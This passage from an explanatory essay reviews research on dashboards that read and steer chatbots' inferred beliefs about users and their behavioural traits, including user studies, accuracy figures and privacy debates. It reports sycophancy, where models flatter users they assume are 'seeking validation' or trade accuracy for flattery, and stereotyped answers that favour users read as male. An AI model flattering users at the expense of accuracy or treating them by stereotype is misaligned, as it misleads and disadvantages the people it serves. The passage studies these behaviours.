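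Other comparisons also favour reading activations over asking the model, though less cleanly. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) asked Kimi to classify users from real conversations. Kimi did no better than always naming the largest group, except on gender and English proficiency, while linear probes on Gemma and Llama mostly beat that baseline in some later layers. Part of the gap could come from using different models for asking and probing. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small project on a 3-billion-parameter Llama, found that the activations clearly separated four age groups but the model was poor at explicitly acknowledging the user's age.

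Asking a model can still reveal assumptions that nobody has built a probe for. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) had models state their assumptions about users. On questions such as "am I in the wrong?", the most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation", and they found evidence that such assumptions help cause the flattering answers. TalkTuner's panel has no gauge for this assumption, though a user who wants an honest opinion might care about it more than about her inferred age.

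### One representation for reading and steering

TalkTuner uses one set of probes to read the user model and another to steer it. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, September 2026) uses a single representation for both. One copy of a model processes a conversation, and a small trainable map compresses its activations into 128 numbers. A second copy gets a multiple-choice question about the user but never receives the conversation. Instead, another trainable map uses the 128 numbers to add to its activations. Training adjusts only the two maps, until the second copy answers as the model does when it has the whole conversation. Anything about the user that affects the second copy's answers has to pass through the 128 numbers.

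Holmov and colleagues tested this on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 13 attributes, including the user's intent and trust in AI. On Llama 3.1, steering through the compressed representation switched the model's answer about the user to the chosen value 78% of the time, compared with 21% for steering the ordinary activations and 13% for random pushes. The gains over ordinary steering were smaller on the other two models, at 23 and 13 percentage points. When the researchers changed one attribute on Llama, the model's answers about the other attributes also changed 37% of the time on average. If TalkTuner's controls have side effects on a similar scale, a user who corrects the model's guess about her gender may unknowingly change its guess about her income as well.

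They also checked whether probes trained on artificial cues work on real chats. Following Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández's *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), they trained probes on prompts that began with an explicit or stereotypical cue about the user. On Llama, these probes scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on the same test. TalkTuner's role-played chats are richer than a single planted cue, so its drop might be smaller, but the result is a good reason not to expect 94% to 98% from its gauges in everyday use.

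The method's standard of truth is a weak point, because Holmov and colleagues define the model's belief as its answer to multiple-choice questions. Of the ways of asking that Transluce tested on the larger Llama, this one did worst on gender. The two teams' findings on Llama 3.1 also seem to disagree about its default user. Holmov and colleagues find that, averaged over many conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model's default user is male, though with low confidence. Choi and colleagues report that when they asked Llama 3.1 models for a third-person story about the user, the main character was almost always a woman. The stories may just follow habits of fiction. If they don't, the network has no single value for gender that governs all its replies, and one gauge could not match both the multiple-choice answer and the story.

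## What happened when people used such dashboards

### TalkTuner's nineteen users

The Harvard team recruited 19 people through advertisements and paid each of them $30 to try TalkTuner. According to *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, all 19 had used chatbots before and had degrees, nine of them doctorates. Sixteen were students or researchers.

Each participant asked the chatbot for a vacation itinerary, an exercise plan, and advice on what to wear to a friend's birthday party. They did one task in an ordinary chat window, one with the dashboard showing the User Model, and one with the dashboard and its controls. The team randomized which task went with which interface but didn't report varying the order of the interfaces. If everyone started with the plain chat and finished with the full dashboard, some of the dashboard's good ratings could come from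 practice, or from people realizing which version the researchers had built.

Participants wanted to see the User Model in future (an average of 6.11 on a 7-point scale) and wanted the controls (6.00). Five said without prompting that they preferred clicking a control to typing out facts about themselves.

After six turns of conversation, the panel's readings of age, gender and education matched what participants had reported about themselves 78% of the time. (The team didn't ask about socioeconomic status.) That is well below the 94% to 98% that the probes reached on synthetic conversations, even though this group was easy to guess. Everyone had a degree and at least 17 of the 19 were between 18 and 64, so a panel that showed "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have scored at least 82% over the whole group. The 78% and 82% are only roughly comparable, because many conversations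 ended before the sixth turn.

The readings were also less accurate for women, averaging 58.6% correct over all turns, compared with 70.4% for men. Of the six women who went beyond four turns, the probes classified three as male. One had asked for camping ideas, one had mentioned enjoying outdoor activities, and one had written, "I don't own any dresses." The team warns that the gap may not be statistically significant with so few people, but the three errors look like ordinary stereotyping.

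Some of the wrong readings still matched how the chatbot behaved. One man kept getting suggestions of dresses, although he had written nothing about his gender. The panel showed "female", which explained the suggestions. Viégas had experienced the reverse mistake in Portuguese, but this user could see it on the panel. The team observed several cases like this, which are better evidence for the gauges than the 78% figure.

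Participants learned more when they used the controls. The same man asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, then set his socioeconomic status to low, and the chatbot cut the trip to eight days when it could have suggested cheaper hotels. The researchers hadn't expected this kind of bias, which supports the essay's case for giving instruments to ordinary users as well as experts. A woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male said it made her sad that the better settings "didn't actually match my profile". Three other participants also got more detailed answers with the male setting. The participants compared only a few replies and were looking for differences, so their comparisons can't show how often the chatbot does this.

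Ten participants trusted the chatbot more when its User Model was accurate. They often trusted it less after finding stereotyped answers, which is reasonable. But it is risky to trust a chatbot more because its User Model is accurate, because it can have a user's age and gender right and still give her false information.

Seeing the readings could also be upsetting. Five participants called it uncomfortable to see the chatbot infer their demographics, and six said that the User Model could be unpleasant to look at, particularly when it was wrong. Viégas and Wattenberg had worried in their essay about unkind gauges, but controls can be unkind too. One participant pointed out that a poor user might have to set her own status to "low" to correct the model.

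### A test of the System Model

The TalkTuner study recorded what people thought of the dashboard but did not test whether it helped them understand the chatbot. A group at the MIT Media Lab tried to test this for the System Model. Their first attempt, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), had 80 people design an emotional-support chatbot. Those who saw a static display of the chatbot's predicted traits trusted it more, but showed no sign of anticipating its behaviour better or designing it differently.

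In 2026, Karny and colleagues tested a display that updates after every message. It shows behavioural scores for six traits of Llama 3.1, in the version with 8 billion parameters. Each trait has an opposite:

| Trait | Opposite |
|---|---|
| Empathetic | Unempathetic |
| Toxic | Respectful |
| Sycophantic | Honest |
| Romantic | Platonic |
| Sophisticated | Simplistic |
| Robotic | Human-like |

To build the empathy gauge, the team had Llama answer 40 questions under pairs of opposing system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asked for compassion and the other for detachment. After using another model to discard answers that didn't fit, the researchers averaged the activations for the warm answers and for the cold ones, then subtracted the cold average from the warm one. This gave them a vector **v** that points from cold to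 warm. The score is

s = **a** · **v** / ‖**v**‖²

where **a** is the list of activations at the end of the user's message, just before the reply begins. The dot product measures how far **a** extends in the direction of **v**, and the division expresses the result in multiples of **v**. A score of 1 therefore means that **a** extends along this direction by the full distance between the cold and warm averages. Finally, the team rescaled the scores to run from −1 to 1, using the extremes from simulated conversations.

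As a check, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write system prompts asking for each trait at ten levels of intensity. The scores followed these levels closely, with R² of at least 0.90 for every trait (1 is a perfect straight-line fit). Single messages affected some gauges much more than others. With a helpful-assistant chatbot, messages designed to bring out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66 on average, while those designed to bring out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The test doesn't show whether Llama's sycophancy barely changed or the gauge missed a larger change.

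A circular chart shows the current scores, with desirable traits in green, potentially harmful ones in red and stylistic ones in grey. A panel below it plots one trait over the conversation. After each message, a label in the chat, such as "Behavioral Swing: Empathetic", names the trait that changed most.

The team recruited 246 people in the United States. Each had two ten-minute conversations, one with a helpful assistant and one with a bolder chatbot willing to play any character. Nobody had a display in the first session. For the second, the team randomly gave 81 people no display, 85 a static chart computed from the system prompt, and 80 the updating display. Participants rated the six traits from −10 to +10 before and after each conversation. The team rescaled these ratings to match the scores and computed each person's error as

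error = √[ (1/6) Σ (rating − score)² ]

where the sum runs over the six traits. The main measure compared the ratings after the conversation with the average scores during it.

People with either display had smaller errors than people without one (d = −0.36), and people with the updating display had smaller errors than people with the static one (d = −0.32). d is the difference between the group averages in standard deviations. Both effects are modest. An effect of −0.36 means that the average person with a display did better than roughly 64% of people without one. The benefit came mainly from conversations with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores also varied more. Participants without a display became more confident during the study that they could predict the chatbot, while those with one did not.

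### Accuracy against what?

The trial's main weakness is that the correct answers were the scores shown on the display. A participant could do well by believing the display, whether or not it was right about the chatbot. The form asked people to rate the "activation level" of each trait, which is closer to asking what the display showed than how the chatbot behaved.

Karny and colleagues reply that seeing the answer can't explain the improvement, because participants had to judge the whole conversation and so had to combine many readings instead of copying one. This is a fair answer to the objection about copying, and it suggests people can follow such a display while chatting. But participants who carefully averaged the readings would have done just as well if the display had been inaccurate.

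One participant, P224, had the updating display and asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and getting into audiobook narration. P224 looked at the display but preferred to judge the replies "on my own", found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the maximum score for empathy. The behavioural score for empathy, however, was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. By that measure, P224 was among the study's least accurate participants, although the paper describes the replies as supportive on the surface.

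If empathy is a quality of the replies, P224 was better placed to judge it than the gauge, because P224 had read the replies and the gauge takes its reading before the reply begins. Karny and colleagues are interested in states that the text may hide, such as a decision to flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Such hidden sycophancy is possible and could harm a user. Hidden coldness behind consistently kind advice is harder to make sense of, unless it predicts something the user would notice later, such as colder replies. The trial didn't test whether it does.

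Another case gives the scores more support. P146 saw only the static chart, which showed slight empathy, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated its empathy at −0.7. The current score, which P146 couldn't see, had fallen to −0.65 when the conversation turned to personal finance, and it stayed low. However, the team picked P146 as an example of low error, so some agreement between the rating and the score was to be expected.

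Nobody had a display in the first session, so it allows a broader comparison. People's ratings were further from the scores after ten minutes of conversation than before it. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player. Karny and colleagues conclude that reading a chatbot's replies doesn't give people an accurate picture of its internal state. Another possible explanation is that the scores were a poor measure of what the replies were like.

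Part of the disagreement may come from the gauge's zero point. The formula measures from the point where all activations are zero, which isn't necessarily halfway between warm and cold. A gauge could therefore rank conversations correctly by warmth and still label a mildly warm one "unempathetic". The team's checks wouldn't reveal this, because they tested whether the scores rise and fall as they should. In the 2025 study, which used a similar formula, people's predictions of empathy correlated well with the scores (r = 0.68) but were higher than the scores on average, which fits this explanation.

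Independent raters could settle much of this by judging the transcripts without seeing the scores. The three people who checked the team's materials rated 60 system prompts, not conversations.

### Who should see the readings

Seven of the 19 TalkTuner participants worried about privacy, some specifically about targeted advertising. Still, one said that if the User Model was always there, "I'd rather see it and be able ...".

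A dashboard turns guesses the network already makes into labelled data. Once a provider runs a probe for income, for example, it has an income estimate for every user, which it could show to them, store or sell. Huang, Yeh and colleagues argue in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) that such interfaces should give people rights to see, correct, erase and transfer the information. These rights would need to cover the provider's copy as well as what appears on the dashboard.

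Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, discussed the problem in *The Atlantic* in May 2025. Weaver quotes his example of a car dealership's AI sales assistant, which by the end of a chat might have produced a firm estimate of how much the buyer is ready to spend. The buyer would want to see that estimate, but the dealer has more reason to.

Zittrain had also tried the Harvard dashboard, according to a passage reproduced in Slashdot's *People Should Know About the 'Beliefs' LLMs Form About Them While Conversing*. He asked for a baby-shower gift, and the panel showed a young, middle-class woman. When he added that the party was on Manhattan's Upper East Side, the status reading rose to upper-class and the chatbot suggested Gucci. When he said that the baby was his boss's and that he would be coming by subway from a factory in Queens, the panel switched to a working-class man and the chatbot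 suggested a blanket. Adjusting the price is arguably good service, but the panel changed the user's gender only because of a factory job and a subway ride.

One Slashdot reader objected that a human could make these deductions too. Wattenberg partly agrees, since he told the Center that nobody expects another person to be a blank slate and that people should think of AI the same way. But a customer who dislikes a shop assistant's assumptions can go to a different one, while the same chatbot may apply its assumptions to millions of people.

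Zittrain wants companies to share with "users or their proxies" what their models "believe" about the users. Berkman Klein Center's *What AI Thinks It Knows About You* (2025) quotes his suggestion that people could then insist on a different belief. Proxies matter because a single user sees only her own conversation. The women discovered that they got better answers as men by switching a control, but a consumer group or regulator could make the same comparison thousands of times and measure the difference.

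At the Center's 2025 workshop, participants wanted more transparency from companies, especially those using chatbots for commercial gain. They proposed giving users access to the traits chatbots infer about them, creating incentives for companies to open their models, and testing probes on real conversations as well as synthetic ones. The drop to 78% in the TalkTuner study supports the last proposal.

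Their fear that displays oversimplify also has some support. TalkTuner's participants asked for finer categories, including non-binary gender and ethnicity, and one complained that the model "puts you in, like, a box". But more detail can make a display harder to understand, since the MIT participants rated the updating display as less clear than the static one. Extra detail also wouldn't have helped P224 if the gauge's zero was in the wrong place, a possibility that a plain label such as "unempathetic" hides.

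### What chatbot products show

No chatbot provider appears to show its users readings from a network's activations. Huang and colleagues compared eleven interpretability interfaces in November 2026. Only TalkTuner and the two MIT displays were for lay users, and all three are research prototypes.

The closest feature in ordinary products is memory, the notes a chatbot keeps about a user for later conversations. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini now lets you see everything it remembers about you* describes a summary that Gemini users can read and change. In *ChatGPT is getting better at remembering everything about you*, Gangwar (2026) reported in June on an OpenAI upgrade that keeps ChatGPT's memories up to date.

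Chatbot memories can be as personal as anything on TalkTuner's panel. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) examined 2,050 memories from 80 ChatGPT users. ChatGPT had created 96% of them without being asked, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. 84% were directly grounded in what the user had provided.

But these are written notes, and a chatbot can make assumptions about a user without writing them down. ChatGPT may never have saved its guess that Viégas was a man, so she could have read every note about herself without finding it.
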